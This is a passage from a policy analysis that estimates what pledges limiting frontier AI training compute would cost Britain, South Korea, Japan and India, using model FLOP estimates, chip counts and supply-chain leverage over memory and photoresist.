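Few jobs would be lost directly. Perhaps one or two thousand people in London work on frontier models, and most could find other well-paid work. But they pay a lot of tax for such a small group. At the top tax rates, Britain collects roughly half of what it costs to employ someone, so OpenAI's £258 million in staff costs for 110 people would yield more than £100 million, although tax on share awards may fall due in a different year. If half of DeepMind's £1.1 billion of expenses in 2024 paid for staff in Britain, taxes on them might add another £250 million or so. DeepMind's corporation tax was probably around £40 million.

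All of that is less than 0.1 per cent of British tax revenue, and only part of it would disappear. The longer-term loss could be greater. DeepMind trains people who later found companies in London, as Silver did, and there would be fewer such founders if the best young researchers had to go abroad to work on the most capable models.

The effect of a pledge on Britain's standing is harder to estimate. An index cited by Chatham House ranked Britain fourth in the world for AI in 2024, behind the United States, China and Singapore. The DeepMind reorganisation has already hurt that reputation. According to a Bloomberg headline cited in Parekh's *'Plot Twists' in Global AI*, it weakened Britain's bid to stay in the AI race. Signing a pledge alone would do further damage, but signing as part of a wider agreement could strengthen Britain's position as a centre for testing and verification, which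 depends more on the AI Security Institute than on Gemini.

Britain would lose little as a host because its largest private projects have stalled. Its loss would be smaller than that of France, which would be restricting a company with its own models, chips and customers. But Britain's loss would still be real under almost any limit that stopped Gemini, even one of 10^27 FLOP, because researchers in London already contribute to training runs that probably exceed it. The French developer could work under that limit for years.

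### The effect on the frontier

If Britain signed alone, frontier AI progress would barely slow. Google might lose weeks or a few months, and OpenAI and Anthropic would continue with slightly smaller teams until they had moved or replaced their London staff. Progress might slow more if some researchers left the field altogether, but most would have offers from companies abroad. The computing power would still be available to others.

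British renunciation would matter more if the United States and China had stopped. Google would then be under an American ban and could not avoid a British one by moving the work to California. The risk would come from researchers who left DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and joined a new developer in Britain.

Such a group would be short of chips. Isambard-AI could complete about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year if it did nothing else. With algorithms improving threefold a year, it would be more than two and a half years before a year-long run on that machine could match a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today. The researchers could save time by working with a country that had more hardware. In France, for instance, Mistral plans to have six times as many H100-equivalents at Bruyères-le-Châtel as Isambard-AI has, but its science team is only about 300 people. A British pledge that covered people as well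 as machines would make such a partnership much harder, though researchers could still emigrate to a country that had not signed.

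## South Korea

Unlike Britain, South Korea has several domestic labs that train large general-purpose models from scratch, and the government supplies many of their chips. Most governments with a model project instead adapt a foreign open-weight model to local languages, which is cheaper, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security. By June 2026 the index listed 21 projects worldwide that were training a model from scratch.

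South Korea's AI models are too small for their renunciation to slow frontier AI development. The country has far more influence through memory chips, because its companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need.

### A contest with eliminations

In June 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT launched the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project to develop a general-purpose model that others can adapt to particular tasks. The goal was a South Korean model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading ones, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Fifteen groups of companies and universities applied, and the ministry chose five, led by LG AI Research, the telecoms company SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. The ministry lends chips to the teams and eliminates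 some after each evaluation.

The first cut, in January 2026, removed Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver's removal showed how strictly the ministry interprets "from scratch". *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), by a team at Naver Cloud, describes a model that handles images as well as text, but Naver had used weights from Alibaba's Qwen for the part that reads images. Another start-up, Motif Technologies, then joined the contest.

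In August the ministry scored four new models, giving up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' assessments and 25 for users' ratings. It eliminated Motif (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*), even though Motif's model had the best result on the Artificial Analysis index. The index scores were 47 for Motif, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Motif objected, but the other three teams were still the only ones left in October.

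Motif's score of 47 is well above the 38 that Mistral Large 4 scored in October, when Mistral's model ranked first outside the United States and China. Either Artificial Analysis changed its index between the two scores or the October ranking left Motif out, so it is unclear which company has the better model.

The ministry marked Motif down for usability and credited Upstage for building its model into the web portal Daum. Much of what the government wants from the contest is therefore a useful service for companies and public bodies, which does not always require a larger training run.

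Each remaining team has about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for the second half of 2026. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026) puts the cost of renting that many for six months at about ₩40 billion ($30 million) per team. The ministry will then choose two finalists, probably in February 2027, and has promised each 1,000 chips throughout that year.

### The size of A.X K1

SK Telecom published enough about its first entry, A.X K1, to estimate the training compute in two ways. The model has 519 billion parameters, divided mostly among 192 groups called experts. It uses only a few experts for each token, so 33 billion parameters are active at a time. SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. With six operations per active parameter per token, that gives

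6 × (33 × 10^9) × 10^13 ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The hardware provides a check. According to SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), the company began with 1,024 of Nvidia's H200 chips, expanded to 1,536 after several days, and trained for about 73 days in all. If the expansion came after five days, the run took about 110,000 chip-days, or 9.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds. Once engineers had tuned the system, each chip performed about 3 × 10^14 operations per second:

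(9.5 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^14) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

This second figure is probably too high, because it assumes full speed throughout. In the first configuration SK Telecom measured, the chips ran at less than a third of the tuned speed, and large runs also lose time to faults. Before training, the company had budgeted 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which lies between the two estimates.

Training A.X K1 took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and a frontier run in late 2026 is roughly 500 to 1,500 times larger. Colossus 2 could repeat the training in about 80 minutes. Even so, the run used twice the compute the MIRI draft allows, while a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed a run fifty times larger.

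The other surviving teams work at a similar scale. The table uses the same rule for their first-round models and SK Telecom's second entry. LG's model, described in the *K-EXAONE Technical Report*, has 236 billion total parameters, and Upstage's Solar Open has about 100 billion.

| Model | Developer | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | SK Telecom | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 |
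| K-EXAONE | LG AI Research | 23 billion | 11 trillion | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Solar Open | Upstage | 12 billion | 20 trillion | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 |

All four models were trained with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP, so the MIRI limit would have forbidden them all, while a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have allowed them.

A.X K2 also illustrates why Scher and colleagues want a low limit. It took less compute to train than A.X K1, yet SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists gains of more than 30 percentage points on some benchmarks, which the company attributes largely to better data. The team had about 16 trillion tokens but used only half because it lacked the chips and time to train on the rest.

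### From 1,000 chips to 10,000

In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea over several years. Up to 50,000 would go to the government, about the same number each to Samsung, SK Group and the carmaker Hyundai, and 60,000 to Naver. It is unclear how many have arrived. The government had already bought about 13,000 Nvidia chips in 2025, and the three teams left in the contest use only about 3,000 between them.

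If all 260,000 chips performed as well as the GB300, they would have the computing power of about 650,000 H100s. That is enough for a training run of 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, which would be a frontier run by the standards of late 2026. But the chips have five buyers, and the manufacturers want many of theirs for designing products and running factories, so a single developer is unlikely to get all of them in one network.

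A separate frontier AI project, which the government plans to start in March 2027, is a more realistic guide to the country's next large training run. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that the preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 convinced ministers and companies that the contest was too small. The government plans to invest ₩4.7 trillion ($3.5 billion) in return for shares, including ₩3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and ₩800 billion for training data. The hardware budget is almost $300,000 per chip, so it presumably also covers servers, networking and other costs.

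Private investors would also have to contribute. At a parliamentary hearing, an opposition lawmaker put their share at ₩11 trillion (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). The ministry has not decided whether to create a special-purpose company for the project.

At the density used earlier for Humain's orders, a Vera Rubin chip equals about seven H100s. The 10,000 government chips would provide about 70,000 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Huawei has at Horinger. They could complete about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, a hundred times the compute used to train A.X K1. A frontier training run in late 2026 is still 5 to 15 times larger, and the gap will probably have widened by the time the chips are working.

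The government accepts that it cannot close that gap. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister responsible, called competing equally with American companies unrealistic and said the project should aim to come close to China's best open-weight models (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). Some experts doubt that the country needs both programmes. One, Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, said that if the frontier project succeeds, companies and public bodies will probably use its model instead of the contest winners' (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

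### High-bandwidth memory

An AI chip can calculate only as fast as its memory delivers numbers to it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of thin memory chips stacked and linked by thousands of tiny vertical connections. Chipmakers place several stacks beside the processor and join them to it with very wide connections. An H100 can read more than 3 trillion bytes per second this way, over thirty times as much as a typical desktop computer can.

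SK Telecom's A.X K1 was too large to fit on one H200 chip, so the company split the model's layers into 16 stages on different chips, which spent part of their time waiting for one another. For A.X K2, the company used the B200, which has more memory, so it needed only eight stages and the chips spent less time waiting.

SK Hynix and Samsung have made about four fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in recent years. The American company Micron makes most of the rest. Nvidia's AI chips and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves all need HBM, so a South Korean refusal to sell it would affect every leading developer.

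The stock of AI compute has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, or by 160 per cent. If South Korea withheld its HBM and production of new chips fell to a fifth, growth would drop to roughly 30 per cent a year. Stockpiles would lessen the effect, and Micron would expand as fast as it could, though new memory factories take years to build. Developers could keep using the chips they already have, so the refusal would slow growth in compute but not end frontier training. By contrast, closing every South Korean model project would barely affect the frontier.

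Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei indicate that China depends on foreign memory too. The United States has restricted HBM sales to China since December 2024, including sales by South Korean factories that use American technology. A South Korean promise not to supply China would therefore mainly help enforce those restrictions.

The government can use this influence only indirectly, because Samsung and SK Hynix are private companies that it would have to restrict through export licences. Liu and Turobov (2026) point out in *AI supply chain country report* that hosting a company's headquarters does not by itself give a government control. An embargo against American wishes is hard to imagine, because Seoul would have to consider retaliation. The two companies' factories need American and Dutch equipment, Nvidia is among their most important customers, and the United States helps defend South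 Korea against North Korea.

South Korea's position would be much stronger within an agreement that Washington and Beijing supported. It could refuse to supply memory to anyone outside the agreement and help inspectors find hidden chips. An H100 uses five working stacks of HBM and a B200 uses eight, so inspectors could compare memory deliveries with the number of AI chips that manufacturers declared. South Korea would also be an obvious candidate for a seat on the MIRI draft's Executive Council.

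### The cost of a South Korean pledge

The contest is a small expense for a government. *“전 국민 무료” 한국 정부가 내놓는 AI 서비스* (2026), from the Korean news site Wikitree, puts the contest's total budget at ₩530 billion, or about $400 million. That figure excludes the companies' own spending. SK Telecom, for example, trained A.X K1 on chips it obtained without government support, according to Digital Today.

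On 2 December 2026 the National Assembly passed a budget for 2027 with ₩9.4 trillion for AI, about 85 per cent more than in 2026. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부* (김, 2026) reports that ₩4.6 trillion of this will pay for chips, data and staff to develop a top-tier domestic model. The frontier project is therefore now funded, and a pledge with a limit of 10^26 FLOP would restrict it, although that limit would not have affected any model in the contest so far.

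South Korea could still avoid most of the waste if it signed soon. The ministry planned to invite applications after the budget passed and choose the companies around February 2027 (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모*), so little of the money can have been spent. Once the chips arrive, a pledge would disappoint private investors who had paid for chips to do more than serve users.

A pledge that limited only training runs would not affect much of the country's other AI spending. President Lee Jae Myung has promised ₩21.3 trillion ($16 billion) for AI, chips and data centres in 2027, on top of funding for a domestic model, according to *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026).

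The political loss is harder to measure. The government wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Ryu has already described it as one, though the 2024 index cited by Chatham House ranked it sixth. The government also wants "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no essential part of its AI depends on a foreign company or state, and in June 2025 it announced $75 billion of investment in sovereign AI. A low training limit would leave the country dependent on foreign models for the hardest tasks. As with France, a worldwide freeze would at least stop its gap with the leaders from widening.

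South Korea's pledge on models would matter more after the United States and China halted. The frontier project would have 70,000 H100-equivalents, twice the computing power that Mistral plans at Bruyères-le-Châtel. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, in two years the project could use a training run of about seven weeks to match a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today. The project's engineers would first have to learn to train at a hundred times the scale of A.X K1, but their work in the contest gives them a start.

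### Paying for other countries' pledges

South Korea could lose more from an American and Chinese pledge than from its own. A halt to frontier training would reduce demand for new AI chips and the HBM they use. Chips that run models for users also need HBM, so sales would not collapse, but developers would have less reason to keep replacing their hardware. The MIRI draft's restrictions on faster AI chips would also hurt SK Hynix, which has profited from supplying each new generation of HBM early.

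The national budget is also exposed to the semiconductor industry. The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026) describes a Future Fund that will spend unexpectedly high tax revenue from the industry on new sources of growth. The government first proposed a fund of ₩162.3 trillion. According to Edaily's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026), the ₩4.7 trillion for the frontier project comes from what appears to be the same fund, so memory sales are probably helping to pay for the country's models.

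If a halt abroad removed a tenth of the revenue behind the proposed fund, the government would lose about ₩16 trillion, more than three times its planned stake in the frontier project. South Korea could not avoid that loss by refusing to sign, because its customers would need fewer memory chips either way.

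## Japan

Japan and the UAE account for nearly two thirds of the disclosed investment in the sovereign AI index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). But no Japanese model is near the frontier, and the largest Japanese training run with published figures used about an eighth of the compute of Mistral Large 4. Much of the Japanese money has only been promised, and the country's main AI programme targets robots and factories.

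### Where the money goes

CNAS adds together announced plans, approved budgets and money already spent, so a government that announces large programmes early will rank high. It tracks computing infrastructure, models and data but doesn't mention chip factories, so it probably leaves out Rapidus, a state-backed company trying to make advanced chips in Hokkaido.

Japanese budgets often combine chips and AI. In November 2024 the government announced more than ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) of support for the two industries by fiscal 2030. If CNAS counted even part of that plan, the plan would explain much of Japan's rank, because the programmes devoted to AI are far smaller. Sovereign Fields' *Global AI Sovereignty Intelligence Map* lists ¥1.23 trillion as the industry ministry's AI budget for fiscal 2026, which runs to March 2027. Only ¥387.3 billion of that is for domestic models, data centres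 and robotics, according to the news site Neuronfeed. Most of the rest is for semiconductors.

| Programme | Public money | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTia, a large domestic model | up to ¥1 trillion | ¥387.3 billion awarded |
| Subsidies for AI cloud computing, 2024 | up to ¥115 billion | many of the chips running |
| FugakuNEXT, a public supercomputer | about ¥110 billion | due around 2030 |
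| Rapidus | about ¥2.4 trillion | test production, with volume production planned for 2027 |

Rapidus has been promised about twice as much as the other three together. Its total includes $4 billion that the government approved in April 2026, according to a Reuters report listed in Stanford HAI's *Sovereignty for Sale*. A limit on training runs would not affect Rapidus, but the MIRI draft would put its factory under supervision if the factory made AI chips.

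FRONTia is the programme that a pledge would restrict. Its promised funding of ¥1 trillion ($6.2 billion) over five years became public in December 2025, and on 30 June 2026 the ministry chose a group led by SoftBank to receive it. 李's *本土模型+千万机器人！日本祭出"主权AI"大计，2.3万亿美元押未来* explains that officials will review the project's milestones every year before paying more, so ¥1 trillion is the maximum. The first award covers 39 per cent of it. Much of that award is probably unspent, since construction of the main computing site doesn't start until April 2027.

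### Noetra and its 27,500 chips

The recipient is Noetra, a company with 44 investors. Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda are the core members, and the others include banks, steelmakers and most of Japan's big robot manufacturers. Noetra plans to install about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips and begin using them in June 2028. The planned site is Sakai, near Osaka, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026).

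Noetra would have about 190,000 H100-equivalents at seven H100s per chip, the ratio used above for South Korea's order. IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026) supports a similar figure. It puts the site's speed at no less than 30 times that of ABCI 3.0, Japan's leading public AI computer, which has 6,128 chips of roughly H100 speed. That implies at least about 184,000 H100-equivalents.

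Noetra's site could complete a training run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, which is between a sixth and a half the size of a frontier run in late 2026. But frontier runs will be larger by the time the site opens. If they keep growing four- to fivefold a year, they will be 15 to 65 times larger than Noetra's by June 2028.

Such a site might use up most of the subsidy. Epoch AI's cost estimates for Stargate UAE come to $19,000 to $30,000 per H100-equivalent, which would put Noetra's site at $3.6 billion to $5.8 billion. Money for salaries and data would have to come from the remainder or from the 44 investors.

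Noetra is focusing on AI that controls machines rather than trying to lead in general-purpose AI. Japanese manufacturers have decades of factory data for this work that American and Chinese developers lack. Noetra's chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, who left SoftBank to run it, calls the project a "last chance" for Japan in this field, according to Stan (2026), in *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*. The government wants about 10 million AI robots at work in 18 sectors by 2040.

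Noetra plans to build general-purpose models before the one for those robots. It plans to start with a reasoning model in fiscal 2026, followed by a model that handles text, images, video and sound by fiscal 2028, and one that represents how the physical world works around 2030. A pledge would therefore cover the first two models, even if inspectors agreed to treat the robot model as a specific application.

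IDC thinks the technical leadership is sound and worries more about the investors. Each investor treats its factory data as secret, and some of them compete with one another. If they withhold their best data, or if each insists on a model suited to its own products, Noetra could produce a mediocre model despite having plenty of chips.

### Who trains from scratch

Several Japanese groups have trained language models from scratch, mostly at a modest scale. The table applies the token-based formula to three models from 2024.

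| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina2-70B | SB Intuitions (SoftBank) | 70 billion | 2.1 trillion | 9 × 10^23 |
| PLaMo-100B | Preferred Networks | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | National Institute of Informatics | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |

Two of the three exceed the limit in the MIRI draft, but a frontier run in late 2026 is at least 450 times larger than the biggest. Developers have disclosed less about the compute used for their newer models, some of which may have needed more. Noetra has drawn its leaders from this small group. Tamba previously led the work on Sarashina, and the head of Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company that also designs chips, directs the joint research. In April SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a plan to hire about 100 AI engineers, a third the size of Mistral's science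 team.

NTT, the former telephone monopoly, also trained its 30-billion-parameter tsuzumi 2 from scratch, and NEC has built its own models. Other companies adapt foreign models. ELYZA, which belongs to the telecoms company KDDI, fine-tunes open-weight models for Japanese. The largest Japanese models have around 700 billion parameters, according to DIGITIMES. Rakuten AI 3.0 is about that size and appears to be an adaptation of DeepSeek-V3, so Japan's largest model may be based on a Chinese one.

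The Japanese government counts at least one model built on foreign models as domestic. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes a trial in which officials use three "domestic" models on a Japanese cloud service: tsuzumi 2, a PLaMo model and Fujitsu's Takane. Fujitsu developed Takane with the Canadian company Cohere, starting from Cohere's models.

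Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up founded in 2023, is moving from adapting existing models to training its own from scratch. It used to argue that training another large model was a waste of effort, and combined existing ones instead. Its Namazu model is a Japanese version of open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek. In October 2026 it announced Sawara, its first family of language models trained from scratch, and it expects to release a small version in spring 2027 (Sakana AI, 2026). The company hasn't said how much compute it will use. *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the intended customers are factories, government offices and defence agencies, which want to run the model on their own machines.

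### SoftBank abroad

SoftBank Corp., a telecoms operator, is the core member of Noetra and owns the developer of Sarashina. Its parent, SoftBank Group, is an investment company that has put most of its AI money abroad.

By October 2026 SoftBank Group had invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI for a stake of about 13 per cent (每经网, *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%*, 2026). That is ten times the ceiling for FRONTia. The group paid $30 billion of it in three instalments during 2026 and sold bonds to raise the last $10 billion. It also controls the chip designer Arm and is helping to build data centres for OpenAI in Texas and Ohio. SoftBank lost ¥1.1 trillion in the three months to September (Kageyama, *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*, 2026), more than the government has promised Noetra over five years.

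A pledge confined to Japanese soil would not affect SoftBank's data centres abroad or its shares in OpenAI. If the pledge also bound Japanese companies abroad, SoftBank might have to stop building or running data centres used for large training runs, because the MIRI draft holds every state involved in a run responsible for preventing it. To cover the OpenAI shares, Tokyo would also have to ban the financing of frontier developers, since a 13 per cent shareholder doesn't train models or control the company that does.

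If a financing ban forced SoftBank to sell in a hurry at 20 per cent less than it had paid, it would lose about $13 billion, twice the FRONTia ceiling. The losses could spread to its lenders. Investors already treat SoftBank as a bet on OpenAI, and its shares fell by as much as 16.58 per cent on 20 November during a wider sell-off of technology stocks.

Selling SoftBank's shares in OpenAI would not slow the company, which would keep the money SoftBank had invested. A promise to provide no new money would have more effect, since SoftBank supplied as much in 2026 as OpenAI was reportedly seeking from all investors in its November round. Other investors could probably fill the gap, though perhaps at a lower share price. SoftBank may not be able to keep borrowing at this rate anyway.

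If the United States signed, much of this loss would fall on SoftBank whatever Japan did. An American ban on frontier training would reduce the value of OpenAI, just as it would reduce South Korean memory sales.

### Photoresists, wafers and Tokyo Electron

Japan's strongest claim to influence is in the early stages of chipmaking. A chip factory coats a polished silicon wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the coating, and another machine develops the coating, much as in film photography. The shares below are rounded industry estimates from recent years, and they change slowly.

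| Product | Main Japanese companies | Japanese share of world sales |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist for the most advanced chips | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | more than 90% |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO | about half |
| Machines that coat and develop wafers | Tokyo Electron | about 90% |

A Japanese embargo on photoresist would have the fastest effect. Photoresist usually keeps for months rather than years, so factories can't build up a large reserve, and chipmakers run long tests before they trust a new supplier. Production of advanced AI chips would probably fall sharply within a year. An embargo on Tokyo Electron's machines would work more slowly, because factories could keep using the ones they have.

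The government can restrict these exports. It has required export licences for 23 types of advanced chipmaking equipment since 2023, and a state-backed fund bought JSR in 2024. Liu and Turobov found that Japanese policy documents on the AI supply chain concentrate on equipment, which suggests that officials know equipment is Japan's strength.

In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea, Japan began to require individual licences for exports of advanced photoresist and two other materials to that country. South Korean factories kept running. Japan approved many of the shipments, and buyers found alternatives, including photoresist from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. They fell far short of a full embargo, but the episode suggests that a pledge should cover Japanese companies' foreign plants as well as exports from Japan.

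Japan could also hardly withhold photoresist from AI chips alone. The same chemicals go into processors for phones and cars, and Japanese suppliers sell to chip factories, which decide what to make. Cutting off those factories would threaten much of the world's electronics industry, including Japan's own. A more practical promise would be to supply only factories that let inspectors count their AI chips.

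The cost to Japan would depend on who else signed the agreement. About two fifths of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2025, or ¥1 trillion, were to China. If China didn't sign and Japan had to stop selling to it, the company could lose as much revenue in one year as the government has promised Noetra over five. If China signed and submitted to inspection, most of those sales could continue.

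### Frontier ability or a fallback

If Japan is funding AI to compete at the frontier, almost any pledge would defeat that purpose. But if it wants a fallback in case foreign supply is cut off, it could accept a high limit and still have one.

Most of the evidence suggests that Japan wants its own models as a fallback in case it loses access to foreign ones. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) concludes that more countries are training their own models because they fear such a loss, and that all these models lag far behind the frontier. The American order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed that the fear was reasonable. Noetra's schedule and size don't fit an attempt to overtake the American or Chinese systems, although Tamba calls it a third option beside them.

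A fallback can be weaker than the best models, but it must be good enough to keep offices and factories working and must run on machines that nobody abroad can switch off. Some of what Japan is buying is weak by that standard. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* advertises a system with frontier performance "without the risk of export controls", but Fugu works by dividing tasks among other developers' models. It could keep working if it lost one supplier, but if the US government cut off all the American models, it would have to rely on open-weight ones. Noetra's own models would still work after such a cutoff, although Noetra would still need Nvidia to replace its chips.

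How much Japan would give up then depends on the limit. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would not affect its current plans, since the Sakai site would need almost six months to complete a run of that size. The site would pass a limit of 10^26 in 17 days, so the pledge would restrict Noetra from 2028. A limit of 10^25 could restrict Noetra sooner, because it will begin on computers that Japanese companies already operate, and in 2025 SoftBank Corp. had enough chips for a 90-day run of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A limit of 10^24 would rule out even a successor the size of PLaMo-100B. Japan would then have to adapt existing open-weight models, a poorer but still usable fallback.

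Even the strictest limit would cost Japan less if it signed before construction starts in April 2027 rather than after. Japan has committed at most the first award of ¥387.3 billion ($2.4 billion) to Noetra, and any chips Noetra had already ordered could run robots and office software instead.

On the effect test, a Japanese promise not to train large models would change nothing at the frontier today. It would matter more after an American and Chinese halt, because Noetra would have almost three times as much computing power as South Korea's frontier project and more than five times as much as Mistral plans at Bruyères-le-Châtel. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, by mid-2028 the Sakai site could train the equivalent of today's 10^27 FLOP model in about five weeks. Noetra's engineers, like South Korea's, would first need practice with much larger training runs. A promise about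 photoresist and chipmaking equipment, which would not require Japan to give up any models, could affect every frontier developer much sooner.

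## India

Indian AI policy is mostly about using AI. The government subsidises computing power, pays for models that work in Indian languages and promotes applications in fields such as farming and health. At Davos in January 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that models of 20 to 50 billion parameters could do about 95 per cent of the work that matters. India's best-known domestic model was trained with about a twentieth of the compute used for Mistral Large 4, so a pledge with a high compute limit would not stop any work there today. But India has 1.4 billion people and one of the world's largest engineering workforces, and its government may care more about what the country could build in fifteen years than about what it is building now.

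### The IndiaAI Mission

The main public programme is the IndiaAI Mission. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion at the time), according to PM India's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. The Mission leaves most chip purchases to private cloud companies, including subsidiaries of Reliance and Tata. It signs them up to rent out their chips at prices set by auction, and the government pays part of the bill for approved users.

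Officials usually measure the IndiaAI Mission by its number of chips. News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* puts the total at more than 38,000 in March 2026. That total includes chips too weak for large training runs. It also covers all the chips companies have agreed to supply, which can be far more than are running. In June 2025, for example, about 17,300 of the 34,333 chips approved by then had been installed, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

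The first auction gives a better idea of how much of the compute is useful. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that it covered 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s, which are similar chips. Together they could perform 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, more than twice the compute of Mistral's run. But it would be hard to use them together because they belong to ten companies. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* lists the six cities where the Mission has data centres.

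Many of the chips are idle. Users were running 7,418 of the 33,099 chips committed, according to the unsigned blog veda.ng, which repeats figures that the Economic Times took from an official letter to the suppliers. A senior official told Business Standard in October 2026 that Indian demand was too low and that suppliers should be free to sell computing time abroad. The government still plans to add 10,000 chips and will buy five years of computing time on them in advance so that the suppliers can attract investors.

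Government bodies are the largest group of users. They ran 78 of the 190 projects approved by March, while start-ups and small firms ran 46 and researchers ran 27. By August there were 237 projects with a combined 9.3 million chip-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Even if every hour were on an H100, they would total about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, less than Mistral used for one model. The average project would get 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is tiny by frontier standards, but a training run that used all of it would need permission under the MIRI draft.

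The Mission has also chosen 20 proposals for new models, 12 for large multimodal models and 8 for small language models. The models released so far include a speech model from Gnani.AI, a video generator from Avataar AI and several multilingual models from BharatGen, a government-funded university consortium.

The Mission had received ₹401 crore by February 2026, less than 4 per cent of its total budget, according to a parliamentary reply cited by veda.ng. A pledge signed soon would therefore waste little public money.

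### Sarvam's two models

Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, has trained the most prominent Indian models. Its *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes two open-weight models that the company trained from scratch in India on the Mission's chips. Both activate only a small part of their parameters for each token, so the token-based formula gives low totals.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOP |
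|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10^23 |
| Sarvam 105B | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 7.4 × 10^23 |

A frontier training run in late 2026 is about 1,400 to 4,000 times larger than the run that produced the 105-billion-parameter model. Colossus 2 could repeat that smaller run in half an hour.

These estimates leave out reinforcement learning, for which Sarvam has published no compute figures. The omission could matter. The company reportedly had 4,096 H100s for six months at a cost of ₹247 crore, of which the government paid 40 per cent in exchange for a possible small shareholding. Those chips could have delivered 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twenty times the estimated total for the two models combined. Some of the difference must have gone on experiments, synthetic training text and idle time, but reinforcement learning would only have to add 35 per cent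 to the larger model's total to push it past 10^24 FLOP.

Sarvam's models do best in Indian languages. In the company's own test, with a Google model as the judge, the larger model won 90 per cent of comparisons on average. It is weaker at the kind of work companies buy frontier models for. On a benchmark of real software bugs, it scored 45, against 66.6 for Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in May 2025.

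Sarvam's next model, announced in July 2026, would be much bigger, with more than a trillion parameters, and would again be built from scratch in India, according to Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. If it activates 30 to 50 billion parameters and trains on 10 to 20 trillion tokens, the training run will take between 2 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The company can afford that. It raised $234 million in June at a valuation of $1.5 billion, mostly from the Indian IT company HCLTech (CNA, *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million*, 2026). By late October it had raised $345 million for the year, 87 per cent of all investment in start-ups building AI for Indian languages (Das, *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports*, 2026). At the Mission's price of about ₹140 an hour for an H100, even the larger run would cost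 around $7 million in chip time, excluding experiments and failed attempts.

### Against the proposed limits

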